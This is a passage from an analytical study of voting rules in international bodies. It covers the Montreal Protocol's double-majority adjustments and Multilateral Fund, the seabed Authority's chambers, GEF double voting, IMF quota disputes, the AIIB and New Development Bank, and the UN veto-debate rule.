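By November 1989 some parties wanted to change the formula. UNEP's *Report of the Legal Drafting Group* (1989) records a proposal that an adjustment should also need the support of two thirds of the parties operating under Article 5. These were developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person each year and had ten extra years to comply. The sponsors, whom the report does not name, wanted "a more balanced decision making mechanism". The lawyers replied that a third test would make decisions harder to reach, and suggested that deleting the consumption test might also achieve the balance.

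Both versions were still under consideration in March 1990, but the London meeting adopted neither. It deleted the consumption test and required separate majorities of the Article 5 parties and of all other parties, in addition to the overall two-thirds majority, so that the two groups in effect voted as two chambers.

According to the London attendance list, 53 states were present as parties, of which about 23 were developing countries and 30 were industrial. If all 53 voted, an adjustment needed 36 votes.

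| States refusing | Under the 1987 formula | Under the 1990 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Any 18 | Block | Block |
| 12 developing countries | Do not block | Block |
| 15 industrial countries | Block if they have more than half of consumption | Block |
| The United States and the 12 EC countries | Block, because of their consumption | Need two more industrial countries |

Developing countries could already have stopped an adjustment if at least 18 of the 23 had voted together. The new formula cut that number to 12. The rejected proposal to require two thirds of Article 5 parties would have cut it to eight. The United States and the EC lost the blocking power that came from their size, but together they needed only two allies among the 17 other industrial countries to block an adjustment.

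Industrial countries also had reasons to drop the consumption test. Under the schedule agreed in London, they had to cut CFCs by 85 percent by 1997 and to zero by 2000, while developing countries had ten more years. If all developing countries had joined and kept their consumption at the 1986 level, an 85 percent cut elsewhere would have raised their share of the total to about 48 percent. After 2000 they would have accounted for nearly all of it. Unless the parties had fixed 1986 as the year to count, the test that protected industrial countries in 1987 would have given developing countries control. UNEP's *Report of the Mechanical Working Group* (1989) had already raised the question of how to count consumption once the parties added new chemicals.

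Deleting the test outright, as the lawyers suggested, would have created a different risk for industrial countries, that developing countries could outvote them. About three quarters of today's parties are developing countries operating under Article 5, enough to reach the overall two-thirds majority by themselves. They cannot impose an adjustment on industrial countries because a majority of the other parties must also agree. Developing countries sought the change to balance the voting, but it now protects industrial countries more.

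India and China, which had not joined, had leverage in London because of the ozone-depleting substances they might consume later. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) quotes the agency's head, Mostafa Tolba, as saying that two newly industrialising nations with over a third of the world's people were outside the treaty, and that there could be no meaningful Protocol without full agreement on incentives for such countries. After the meeting adopted the Amendment, India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries, that the new one met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate spoke of useful progress and promised to recommend ratification, but neither delegate singled out the voting rule.

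### The Multilateral Fund

The London Amendment also created a Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. Industrial countries finance it according to the UN's scale for dues. An earlier proposal would have charged them in proportion to their CFC consumption in 1986.

An Executive Committee of fourteen members, seven from each group, supervises the spending. The first industrial members were Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany. The first developing members were Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Jordan, Malaysia, Mexico and Venezuela. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. With all fourteen voting, a decision needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. Any five members can therefore block a decision, and so can any four from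 the same group.

The parties as a whole decide the Fund's budget and policies by the same double majority, as UNEP's *Annex II* (1990) sets out. At the IMF, countries that contribute more have more votes. Under the Protocol, the largest contributor has one vote, but it can usually find enough other contributors to block a decision. The contributors were wary of repeating this arrangement elsewhere. One major potential donor said in London that the Fund should not become a precedent, and the Amendment states that it does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems.

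Developing countries also gained a protection that does not depend on winning votes. Under the amended Article 5, their ability to comply "will depend upon" the money and technology they receive. A country that cannot comply because these fall short can notify the Secretariat. Nobody can then start the non-compliance procedure against it until the parties have met to consider its case, which they also decide by double majority.

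Not everyone in the developing group was satisfied with equal numbers. The delegate of Trinidad and Tobago pointed out that environmental change especially threatened small islands and low-lying countries, and hoped that decision-making bodies would explicitly represent them in future.

### What the parties have adjusted

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings. The table gives their main effects.

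| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End of CFCs by 2000, instead of a 50 percent cut; end of most halon use by 2000, instead of a freeze |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End of CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996, and of halons by 1994, in industrial countries |
| Vienna, 1995 | Lower cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first substitutes for CFCs; first schedule for ending methyl bromide, a pesticide |
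| Montreal, 1997 | Earlier end of methyl bromide, by 2005 in industrial countries and 2015 in developing ones |
| Beijing, 1999 | Limits on the extra production that industrial countries could keep up to supply developing ones |
| Montreal, 2007 | End of HCFCs ten years earlier, by 2020 in industrial countries and 2030 in developing ones, apart from small amounts for servicing |
| Quito, 2018 | A few more permitted uses for the small remaining amounts of HCFCs |

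The changes varied greatly in size. The London adjustments turned a partial cut into a complete phase-out, whereas one of the Vienna adjustments lowered a figure in the formula for the HCFC cap from 3.1 to 2.8 percent, as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows. Parties can also use adjustments to relax controls, as they did in the Quito decision.

### A vote that nobody has called

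The London meeting adopted its adjustments by consensus, and no later adjustment is known to have gone to a vote. In more than three decades, then, the parties have apparently never used the double majority to decide on an adjustment.

Even so, the rule can influence a consensus, because a state that objects to an adjustment alone knows that the others can outvote it. The rule also restrains states that want stricter controls than the others will accept. In London, thirteen industrial countries declared that they would phase out CFCs by 1997, three years before the agreed date. The European Commission associated itself with them and said it had "reluctantly accepted" the slower schedule. Even with all twelve EC countries, this group would have had only 21 votes, and it needed 36.

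The voting rule may have shaped this result, but the same countries might have held back under any rule to keep everyone's support. Two years later the parties agreed on 1996, earlier than the thirteen had asked for, which suggests that better technology and worse news about the ozone layer mattered more than voting power.

The parties have never put an adjustment to a vote, so no powerful state has had to carry out one it voted against. The United States, the Soviet Union and later China accepted that others could bind them by vote, which is more than they accepted at the IAEA, but there is no evidence of whether they would have obeyed.

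Adjustments bind states automatically, and this has mattered even without a vote. Once governments agree to new limits at a meeting, those limits bind the state internationally without its legislature's approval, and a government cannot escape them by failing to ratify.

### Why states accepted the power

Cheap substitutes, the most common explanation for the Protocol's success, explain its later tightening better than the original bargain. In 1987 the substitutes cost more than CFCs and worked slightly less well, and opponents of controls argued that alternatives did not exist or were too expensive. Reinstein says that the 50 percent cut was a signal to industry to get substitutes running, and that it worked. When the parties accepted the power to adjust the controls, they did not yet know how cheaply they could use it. By 1990, when they agreed to end CFCs altogether, they knew much more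 about what was feasible.

Industry's support also varied by company and over time. The American company DuPont was working on alternatives, while the British producer ICI did not yet have any. Reinstein thinks this helps explain European resistance. American industry had already lost most aerosol uses to a 1978 ban and wanted its foreign competitors to face the same limits. Once the treaty existed, companies could influence how it developed. Industry experts sat with government experts on the panel that assessed technology and costs, and some sat behind Reinstein during the negotiations to answer technical questions. This gave producers some assurance that the parties would not vote for requirements that industry could not meet.

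The trade rules reduced what a state could gain by staying out. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990, and could later restrict products that contained them. Reinstein gives the example of a South Korean refrigerator made with cheap CFCs, which could have undercut American models if the United States had kept its market open. He says that every country eventually joined and that the parties never had to impose the restrictions. South Korea attended the London meeting as an observer and joined in 1992. The London Amendment extended the trade rules by treating a party that rejected the controls on a new chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical. The rules therefore give states a reason to ratify amendments and to stay in the treaty after an adjustment they dislike.

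Money was probably decisive in bringing India and China into the Protocol. A preliminary study presented in early 1990 put the extra cost to India at $1.2 billion up to 2010, although delegates questioned some of its assumptions. UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Second Meeting* (1990) records one delegation's warning that developing countries could not comply on time without an agreement on funding. Britain offered the Fund at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. China ratified the London Amendment on 14 June 1991, according to *Speaking Note*, a British government briefing on the treaty. That month the parties raised the interim Fund to $200 million, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). India joined in 1992.

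Both countries stayed out of the 1987 treaty and joined the amended one. This would be close to a test of whether the voting rule mattered if the Amendment had not also changed the funding and the terms for technology. The working groups spent whole sessions on funding and recorded only brief exchanges about the voting rule for adjustments, so funding probably mattered more. The two are hard to separate completely, because the double majority also gave developing countries a say over the Fund. Several of them had asked for the parties to control the Fund directly, through an executive committee.

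Every group could accept the adjustment power because it was narrow. Adjustments apply only to chemicals that a state has already agreed to control, and they change amounts and dates, which companies can plan for. The most sensitive use was that of halons, which both the United States and the Soviet Union needed for fire protection in military aircraft. The 1987 text only froze halon consumption, and the London adjustments that ended it allowed exceptions for essential uses. A majority could therefore force a superpower to replace the chemicals in its refrigerators, but the rules left room for the military uses it was least willing to give up.

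## Votes by chamber and by contribution: the deep seabed and the Global Environment Facility, 1982 to today

Governments redesigned two international bodies in 1994, largely to satisfy the countries with the most money. At the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining of the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, groups of states with a special stake gained the power to block decisions. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund for environmental projects in poorer countries, began to count votes both by country and by money contributed. The United States joined the fund but has never become a full member of the Authority, although the new rules there met most of its demands about voting.

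### What the United States rejected in 1982

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea covers navigation, fishing, pollution and much else. Part XI deals with the deep seabed, where lumps of rock called nodules contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Part XI treats these minerals as the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority was to license miners and also mine for itself, through a company called the Enterprise.

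The negotiating conference adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and in July President Reagan announced that the country would not sign. He noted that the states voting no or abstaining produced more than 60 percent of world output and paid more than 60 percent of contributions to the UN (Reagan Library 1982).

*The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) sets out the American complaints about voting. An Assembly with one vote per state would make general policy. The United States had no guaranteed seat on the 36-member Council, which would make the decisions that affected miners. The Council needed consensus to adopt regulations, propose treaty amendments or distribute money, but it could take other important decisions by a two-thirds or three-quarters majority, so its members could outvote the largest economies.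 A later review conference could impose amendments on the United States without its consent. American officials wanted countries with major economic interests to know that they "can prevent decisions adverse to their interests".

Voting was only one complaint, and perhaps not the most serious. The Convention also capped seabed production, made private miners share their technology, and allowed national liberation movements to receive some of the revenue. James Malone, who had led the American delegation, gives far more space to these provisions than to votes in *The United States and the Law of the Sea after UNCLOS III* (1983). He objected above all to an international body with the power to redistribute wealth, and called the idea behind it socialist.

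Malone also thought the United States could do well outside the Convention. He reasoned that the Convention's navigation rules restated customary law, which protects every country, so the navy would lose nothing. American companies could mine under the US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. In September 1982 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed to consult one another before issuing licences and to encourage miners to settle overlapping claims.

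### The chambers of 1994

Most other industrial countries signed the Convention but did not ratify it. The UN Secretary-General began informal talks in 1990 to meet their objections. By 1993 the talks had become urgent, because the Convention would soon have enough ratifications to enter into force without the industrial countries. Commercial mining was by then not expected until the next century, so developing countries had less revenue to lose by making concessions. They also risked having an Authority with few members able to mine the seabed or fund the Authority's work.

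The result was the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. The Assembly adopted it in July by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Russia abstained because it thought the terms for early investors favoured the United States.

The Agreement kept one vote per state on the Council but divided most members into chambers. The Nixon administration had proposed this method for a seabed body in 1970, according to UNCLOS Debate, a website about the American argument over the Convention.

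| Seats | Who qualifies | How the chamber blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Large consumers or importers of the metals | 3 votes |
| 4 | States from among the eight largest investors in seabed mining | 3 votes |
| 4 | Major exporters of the same metals from mines on land, including at least two developing countries | 3 votes |
| 6 | Developing countries with special interests, such as island, landlocked or very populous states | A majority of these six and the developing countries in the next row, voting as one chamber |
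| 18 | States elected for regional balance | Developed countries in this group belong to no chamber |

An ordinary decision of substance needs two thirds of the votes, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. If all 36 members vote, 24 can pass a decision and any 13 can block it. Three exporters can also block it, even if the other 33 members are in favour. The Montreal Protocol requires a majority of each group to support an adjustment, whereas here a chamber blocks a proposal only if a majority of it votes against, so a chamber that splits two against two does not block it.

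The Agreement reserves a seat among the consumers for the United States, as the state with the world's largest economy when the Convention entered into force in November 1994. China therefore cannot take the seat by growing larger. But the seat does not carry a veto over ordinary decisions, since the United States would need two of the other three consumers to block one. Oxman expected, reasonably in 1994, that major industrial states would control both the consumers' and the investors' chambers. But the Agreement also reserves a consumer's seat for Eastern Europe's largest economy, which is Russia. If China and Japan held the other two seats, the United States would need the support of two of Russia, China and Japan to block a decision.

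It would have more power over rules and money. The Council still needs consensus to adopt mining regulations, so one member can stop them. Decisions with financial consequences must be based on recommendations from a 15-member Finance Committee, which also decides questions of substance by consensus. The five largest contributors have guaranteed seats on this committee until the Authority can cover its administrative costs from other sources. The Assembly lost much of its independence. On any matter the Council also deals with, the Assembly can accept the Council's recommendation or send it back, but cannot substitute its own decision.

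The Agreement reverses the usual burden for mining applications. Once a technical commission recommends an application, it succeeds unless the Council rejects it, normally within 60 days. Rejection requires two thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber. Oxman writes that any three industrial states in a four-member chamber could save an application, but under the Agreement's wording two are enough, because their votes would prevent a majority for rejection in that chamber.

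The changes went well beyond voting. Governments dropped the production caps, the review conference, the compulsory sharing of technology and the duty to pay for the Enterprise's first mine. Developing countries kept the principle of common heritage and gained a chamber through which they can block decisions themselves.

### Why the Senate did not follow

The United States signed the Agreement on 29 July 1994, the day after its adoption, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention that October. The United States could be a provisional member of the Authority until November 1998, when the Agreement required such memberships to end. The Senate had not acted by then, so the United States lost its membership.

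Other Western governments did join. The US *Senate Executive Report 110-9* (2007) notes that every NATO member except Turkey and the United States belonged to both agreements, and that most had waited for the 1994 changes. Their wait is good evidence that the changes mattered to them, but it doesn't show how much the voting rules mattered compared with the new terms for miners.

A month after Clinton submitted the treaty, Republicans won control of the US Senate. Jesse Helms, who opposed the Convention, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and held no hearings on it. Under friendlier chairmen, the committee recommended approval in 2004 and again in 2007. *Senate Executive Report 108-10* (2004) states that the Agreement had met American objections. But the full Senate never voted. A treaty needs two thirds of the senators voting, and in 2012, 34 of the 100 declared that they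 would oppose this one, enough to defeat it.

Some opponents still objected to the voting rules. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* argues that a simple majority of the Council could label a question procedural and then decide it by simple majority. The San Francisco negotiators had argued over a similar problem in 1945. The danger is smaller than opponents suggest, because Article 161 of the Convention requires the higher majority for any question whose category is in dispute, unless the Council decides otherwise by that same majority. The 1994 Agreement did not remove this safeguard. The opponents are right, however, that the United States would have no veto of its own over ordinary decisions.

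Other objections had nothing to do with votes. Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* argues that Reagan objected to more than the mining provisions, contrary to the common view. The Convention also requires coastal states to pay the Authority a share of revenue from resources on the continental shelf more than 200 miles from shore. Malone pointed out in 1983 that customary law imposes no such duty, and the 1994 Agreement kept the payment requirement. Senators who believed that custom already protected navigation saw little reason to accept these payments, or any new international body, in return for navigation rights.

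American negotiators had asked for influence in proportion to their country's interests, and they accepted chambers as a way to get it. This does not fit well with Forethought's tentative suggestion that the Authority lost the United States by refusing weighted voting. Weighting votes by economic size might have taken one argument away from the treaty's opponents, but it would hardly have satisfied a senator who objected to paying the Authority at all.

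### Mining outside the Authority

For three decades the American absence had little practical effect, because nobody was ready to mine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law, including for international waters. Within days the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine nodules in the Pacific. The firm's other subsidiaries already held exploration contracts from the Authority.

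Delay at the Authority had given the company a reason to look elsewhere. Under the 1994 Agreement, the Council has two years to finish mining regulations once a state requests them for a company that plans to apply. Oxman describes this deadline as a response to American concern about access. Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors one of The Metals Company's subsidiaries, made such a request in 2021. The Council missed the deadline in July 2023 and was still negotiating when Trump signed his order. Disputes over environmental damage and payments would have slowed the work under any voting rule. But the Council also needed consensus, which protects large states from regulations they don't want and made these regulations harder to finish.

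China's foreign ministry said the next day that the American order violated international law. China holds more exploration contracts from the Authority than any other country, so it has a commercial interest in the Authority's exclusive right to issue them. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, also objected to unilateral mining, and in July 2025 the Council asked its technical commission to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations. President Macron of France, which was a partner of the United States in the 1982 arrangement, criticised the rush to mine too. James (2026) argues in *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* that the United States is letting companies bypass UN protections.

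The United States has continued anyway. By October 2026 the areas companies were claiming under American law rivalled the Authority's licensed areas in size, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, had certified The Metals Company's exploration application, the first it certified under Trump. Conservation groups sued on 30 September. Their main complaint was that NOAA had not let the public see the documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

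In November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). On 4 December a second applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026), announced that NOAA had found its application for an exploration licence fully compliant. The first American exploration leases (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026) are separate because they cover the country's own waters.

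This outside option is weaker than the one Malone had in 1982. Britain, France and Germany have since joined the Authority, whose members, about 170 in all, have promised under the Convention not to recognise mining rights claimed outside it. An American licence can protect a company from American rivals, but the members' promise may make lenders and buyers cautious. So far this has not persuaded the United States to join.

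### Sixty percent of countries and sixty percent of money

The Global Environment Facility began as a pilot programme of the World Bank, with two UN agencies as partners, and in April 1992 its participants agreed to change its structure. Developing countries wanted nearly equal votes, as at the UN, while donors preferred the World Bank's method, which, like the IMF's, ties votes largely to financial contributions. Both sides had reasons to settle, because the 1992 climate treaty put the GEF in charge of its funding for an interim period but called for the fund to be restructured with universal membership. Talks broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in December 1993 and succeeded in Geneva three months later.

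The new Council has 32 members, with 16 representing developing countries, 14 developed countries and two Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It normally decides by consensus. If that fails, a member can ask for a formal vote, which counts the countries each member represents and their contributions rather than Council seats. To pass, a proposal needs the support of 60 percent of all participating countries and of countries that have provided 60 percent of all contributions.

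Suppose the GEF has 30 donors that have paid 98 percent of the money and 150 recipients that have paid the other 2 percent in equal amounts. A proposal needs the votes of 108 of these 180 participants.

| Countries acting together | Share of countries | Share of contributions | Can they pass a proposal? | Can they block one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 recipients | 83 percent | 2 percent | No | Yes |
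| 75 recipients | 42 percent | 1 percent | No | Yes |
| All 30 donors | 17 percent | 98 percent | No | Yes |
| Two donors that paid 21 and 20 percent | 1 percent | 41 percent | No | Yes |
| One donor that paid 21 percent | 0.6 percent | 21 percent | No | No |
| All 30 donors and 78 recipients | 60 percent | 99 percent | Yes | Yes |

The double count stops the donors in this example from passing proposals without the support of a single recipient, as they could if votes were weighted only by money. It also stops the recipients from spending the donors' money as they like, which they could do if all votes were equal. But a few large donors can block a proposal far more easily than recipients can, since about half of the recipients would have to act together.

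The shares of the two largest donors in the table are close to the real ones. In 1994 governments pledged about $2 billion, including $430 million from the United States and about $415 million from Japan. If only those pledges counted, the two could block a proposal together, but neither could block one alone. The formal count includes all contributions since the pilot programme, so a donor that stops paying keeps some weight, which shrinks only as others pay more.

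Donors accepted a GEF voting rule that gave them less control than they had at the World Bank, probably because the alternatives were worse for them. Each new environmental treaty might have created its own fund, and the Montreal Protocol's fund had already given developing countries half the seats on its Executive Committee. Donors kept the World Bank as trustee and gained a vote count weighted by contributions. Recipients gained a collective veto over spending and a place in a fund they had criticised as a donors' club.

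The rule also exposed donors to little risk. Each donor decides how much to pledge when the fund needs more money, so a vote determines how the GEF spends contributions but cannot oblige a government to increase them. The founding document is better protected. The Global Environment Facility (2023) prepared a draft decision for its Assembly under which amendments would be approved by consensus and then go to the agencies that run the fund.

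### What the protective rules could and could not do

The United States obtained a reserved seat, a chamber and a consensus rule for financial decisions at the Authority and still did not join, so a protective rule does not guarantee that a powerful state will join. It is harder to tell whether such a rule is necessary. Most NATO members stayed out of the Convention until industrial states gained blocking power, but the terms for miners improved on the same day, so either change may have persuaded them. At the GEF, nobody tested whether donors would have paid into a fund with equal votes. The United States and the Soviet Union had joined the IAEA without a veto, but its Board could do little to them. Some power to block is probably necessary where a body controls money or an industry that a powerful state cares about. It need not be an individual veto, since the United States accepted a GEF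 in which it could block an ordinary decision only with the help of other members.

The two bodies also differed in who had to approve them. The World Bank and the two UN agencies adopted the GEF's founding document, which was not a treaty, so the United States could take part without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress had only to provide the money. The seabed agreement needed the votes of two thirds of the senators, none of whom had negotiated it. The 1994 negotiators dealt with nearly all the objections the Reagan administration had listed twelve years earlier, but the senators who blocked the treaty could raise others.

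The United States also gave up little by staying out of the Authority for thirty years, except a vote on rules for an industry that did not yet exist. It could keep using the sea lanes under customary law without joining, whereas the Montreal Protocol threatened outsiders with trade restrictions.

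## Disputes over unequal votes since 2006 and their effect on legitimacy

The United States could stay out of the Seabed Authority without losing much. Few governments have a similar choice about the IMF or the Security Council, so those that resent the distribution of votes have mostly stayed in and argued for new rules. A few have also founded their own banks.

### Small shifts at the IMF

By the early 2000s the economies of China and other emerging countries had grown much faster than their share of IMF votes. In September 2006 IMF members agreed to raise the quotas of the four most underrepresented countries: China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey. A second agreement, in March 2008, raised the quotas of 54 countries and tripled every member's basic votes. According to the IMF (2008), the two rounds increased the voting shares of 135 countries, but by a combined total of only 5.4 percentage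 points. China gained the most, 0.88 points, while Britain and France lost 0.64 each.

The 2008 agreement also replaced five quota formulas with one:

calculated quota share = (0.5Y + 0.3O + 0.15V + 0.05R)^0.95

Y is a country's share of world output, O its share of international payments and receipts, V its share of a measure of how much its receipts and capital flows vary, and R its share of official reserves. The Fund then rescales the results to add up to 100. The exponent slightly favours small countries. If one country scores 100 times as much as another inside the brackets, its calculated quota is about 79 times as large.

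IMF members use the quota formula as a guide and then bargain. China's actual quota in 2019 was 6.4 percent of the total, about half of what the formula gave it, according to Brookings' *The governance of the International Monetary Fund at age 75*.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Votes before the 2006 round | 17.02 percent | 2.93 percent |
| Votes after the 2006 and 2008 rounds | 16.73 percent | 3.81 percent |
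| Votes in 2025 | 16.49 percent | 6.08 percent |
| Share of world output in 2024 | About 26 percent | 17.7 percent |

Most of China's gain came from a package that members agreed in 2010. China's share of the votes has roughly doubled since 2006, but its share of world output rose about fivefold between 2000 and 2024. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, finds in *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) that no other member has so large a gap between output and votes. The United States also has fewer votes than its output would justify, but it chose to let its share fall while protecting its veto.

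Closing China's gap could end the American veto. If China's votes rose to 17.7 percent and all other members gave up votes in proportion, the American share would fall to about 14.5 percent, and China would become the only country able to block an 85 percent decision alone. The United States could keep its veto if European countries and Japan gave up more votes, or if its own votes also rose towards its share of output. In the second case, both China and the United States would have a veto.

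### Five years in Congress

The 2008 agreement was meant to be a first step. The IMF's *Fourteenth General Review of Quotas*, a paper for the 2010 round, reports a widely held view that members' dissatisfaction was undermining the Fund's effectiveness and legitimacy. In December 2010 members agreed to double total quotas and to move about 6 percent of quotas and votes to emerging and developing countries. Advanced European countries would also give up two of the 24 seats on the Executive Board.

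The package took effect only in January 2016, because the US Congress had not approved it sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015) explains how Congress could delay a package for 188 countries. The quota increases needed consent from members with 70 percent of quotas, and the other members could reach that share without the United States. But members had tied the increases to an amendment on how they choose directors, and the United States could block that amendment with its 16.74 percent of the votes.

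This link protected the American veto during the delay. If all other members had doubled their quotas while the United States kept its old one, the American share of quotas would have fallen from 17.67 percent to about 10 percent.

The United States stood to lose little. Its quota would rise from $58.5 billion to $115.2 billion, but an equal cut in its commitment to a separate lending arrangement would keep its total commitment at about $154 billion. It would also keep its veto. Opponents in Washington argued that the Fund already had enough money, and that emerging economies might use their extra votes to support policies that advanced economies disliked. Supporters argued that countries such as China, India and Brazil might set up alternatives to the Fund if they were not given a larger role in it.

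President Obama's administration asked for approval in three successive budgets. Congress gave it in December 2015, with conditions. The Treasury had to seek an end to the exemption that had let the Fund make very large loans to Greece despite doubts that it could repay, and the American director had to consult Congress before approving such loans in future. The Fund's board abolished the exemption the next month. Congress had used the American veto over quotas to influence lending policy, which the United States cannot veto.

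### More money, the same votes

A further quota review ended in 2020 without an increase. In December 2023 members agreed to raise every quota by 50 percent, which gives the Fund more permanent resources but leaves vote shares unchanged. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* notes that the United States would keep its veto.

Even this increase has stalled. It needs consent from members with 85 percent of quotas, but by 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States, with about 17.4 percent, had not. Its consent alone would have raised the total above 90 percent, and without it the total could not have exceeded about 82.6 percent. Italy and Mexico had not consented either, but neither could have stopped the increase alone.

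The executive branch supports the increase. President Trump's budget request for 2026 asked Congress to approve it. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the Fund's head, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic about approval that year. In May the Fund extended the deadline to 15 November. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that on 14 October the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States was still working to get Congress's approval.

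Members have also postponed the argument about shares. In 2024 they committed to developing approaches to a realignment by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group that monitors the Fund, reports that they put this off until spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles. The resulting *Diriyah Guiding Principles*, which the IMF published in April 2026, say that quotas should better reflect members' positions in the world economy. But they also say that members should protect the poorest countries' shares and avoid "excessive change" in any country's share in a single review. Members have agreed to work on a new formula but have not yet written it.

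Bessent also supports a new formula, and wants any realignment to reflect members' relative positions in the world economy. But he says the Fund has enough resources and that future reviews should depend on whether it needs more. This could delay a realignment, because members usually change quota shares when they add money. Giving one country a larger part of a growing total is much easier than persuading another to accept a smaller quota.

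### Banks with other voting rules

While Congress was considering the 2010 package, China and other emerging economies founded two development banks. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed in July 2014 to create the New Development Bank, headquartered in Shanghai. China had proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013, and it opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members.

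The five founders of the New Development Bank each subscribed $10 billion and received a fifth of the votes, although China's economy was larger than the other four combined. As more countries join, the founders together must keep at least 55 percent of the votes, and no new member can have more than 7 percent. The most important decisions need two thirds of the votes and the support of four of the five founders, so any two founders can block them but no single founder can.

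The AIIB weights votes mainly by capital. Its most important decisions, such as electing a president or increasing the bank's capital, need three quarters of the votes and two thirds of the members. China has 26.4 percent of the votes, just enough for a de facto veto over these decisions.

| | IMF | AIIB | New Development Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share of votes | United States, 16.49 percent | China, 26.4 percent | Five equal founding shares |
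| Rule for the most important decisions | 85 percent of votes, sometimes with a count of members | 75 percent of votes and two thirds of members | Two thirds of votes and four of five founders |
| Who can block alone? | United States | China | Nobody |

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2015 that China had offered to forgo a veto at the AIIB to attract European members. When the final rules gave China a veto anyway, Chinese officials said it was a natural result of the capital formula and might not last, since new members would dilute China's share. More than ten years later China still has the veto, and its dominance has drawn complaints like those about the United States at the IMF. In 2023 the bank's communications director, a Canadian, resigned and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. The bank rejected the allegation, but Canada suspended its participation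 indefinitely.

### Did exclusion create the new banks?

The Congressional Research Service writes that observers widely see China's dissatisfaction with its votes as one factor behind the AIIB. The timing fits, because the AIIB and the New Development Bank both took shape while the 2010 package was waiting for Congress to approve it. The New Development Bank's founders also made this connection. At the summit where they created the bank, they said they were "disappointed and seriously concerned" about the delay and that it was harming the IMF's legitimacy.

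Underrepresentation at the IMF does not seem to be the main reason countries supported the AIIB. Britain, France and Germany joined in 2015, against American advice, even though all three had more IMF votes than their output would justify. They wanted influence in the bank and good relations with China. China remained interested in the AIIB after the 2010 package took effect and raised China's IMF votes by more than half.

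Unlike the IMF, the new banks finance roads, power plants and other projects, as the World Bank does. China had similar complaints about its votes at the World Bank, and those may have mattered more than its complaints about the IMF. But Asia needed more infrastructure finance than existing banks supplied, and China had large reserves and construction companies looking for work abroad. It would therefore have had reasons to found a bank even with a fair share of votes elsewhere.

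The closest substitute for the IMF was a $100 billion currency reserve arrangement that the same five countries agreed in 2014. A member could draw only 30 percent of its maximum without an IMF programme. The founders were unhappy with the IMF, but they still relied on it to decide whether a borrower's policies were sound.

Blocked reform probably made the new banks more attractive and helped their founders justify them, but a timely vote in Congress would probably not have prevented them. China's conduct at the AIIB also suggests that it objected less to privileged votes than to its own small share of them.

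### A debate after every veto

Many critics of the Security Council likewise want permanent seats for their own countries. Others have tried to discourage use of the veto. In April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted a rule proposed by Liechtenstein. The Assembly must now meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the situation, unless it is already discussing it in an emergency session. The member that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to explain itself, and the debate cannot overturn the veto.

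The Assembly adopted the rule without a vote, and the United States, Britain and France were among its sponsors. They could support it safely because it left the Charter unchanged.

From then until September 2025, permanent members vetoed 17 draft resolutions, not counting amendments. Russia vetoed ten, three of them together with China, on subjects including Ukraine, Syria, North Korea and Sudan. The United States vetoed the other seven, six on the war in Gaza and one on Palestinian membership of the UN. Britain and France vetoed none. There is no sign in this record that the debates deterred Russia or the United States, although both had unusually strong reasons to use the veto because of two major wars. We cannot know whether they would have cast more vetoes without the rule.

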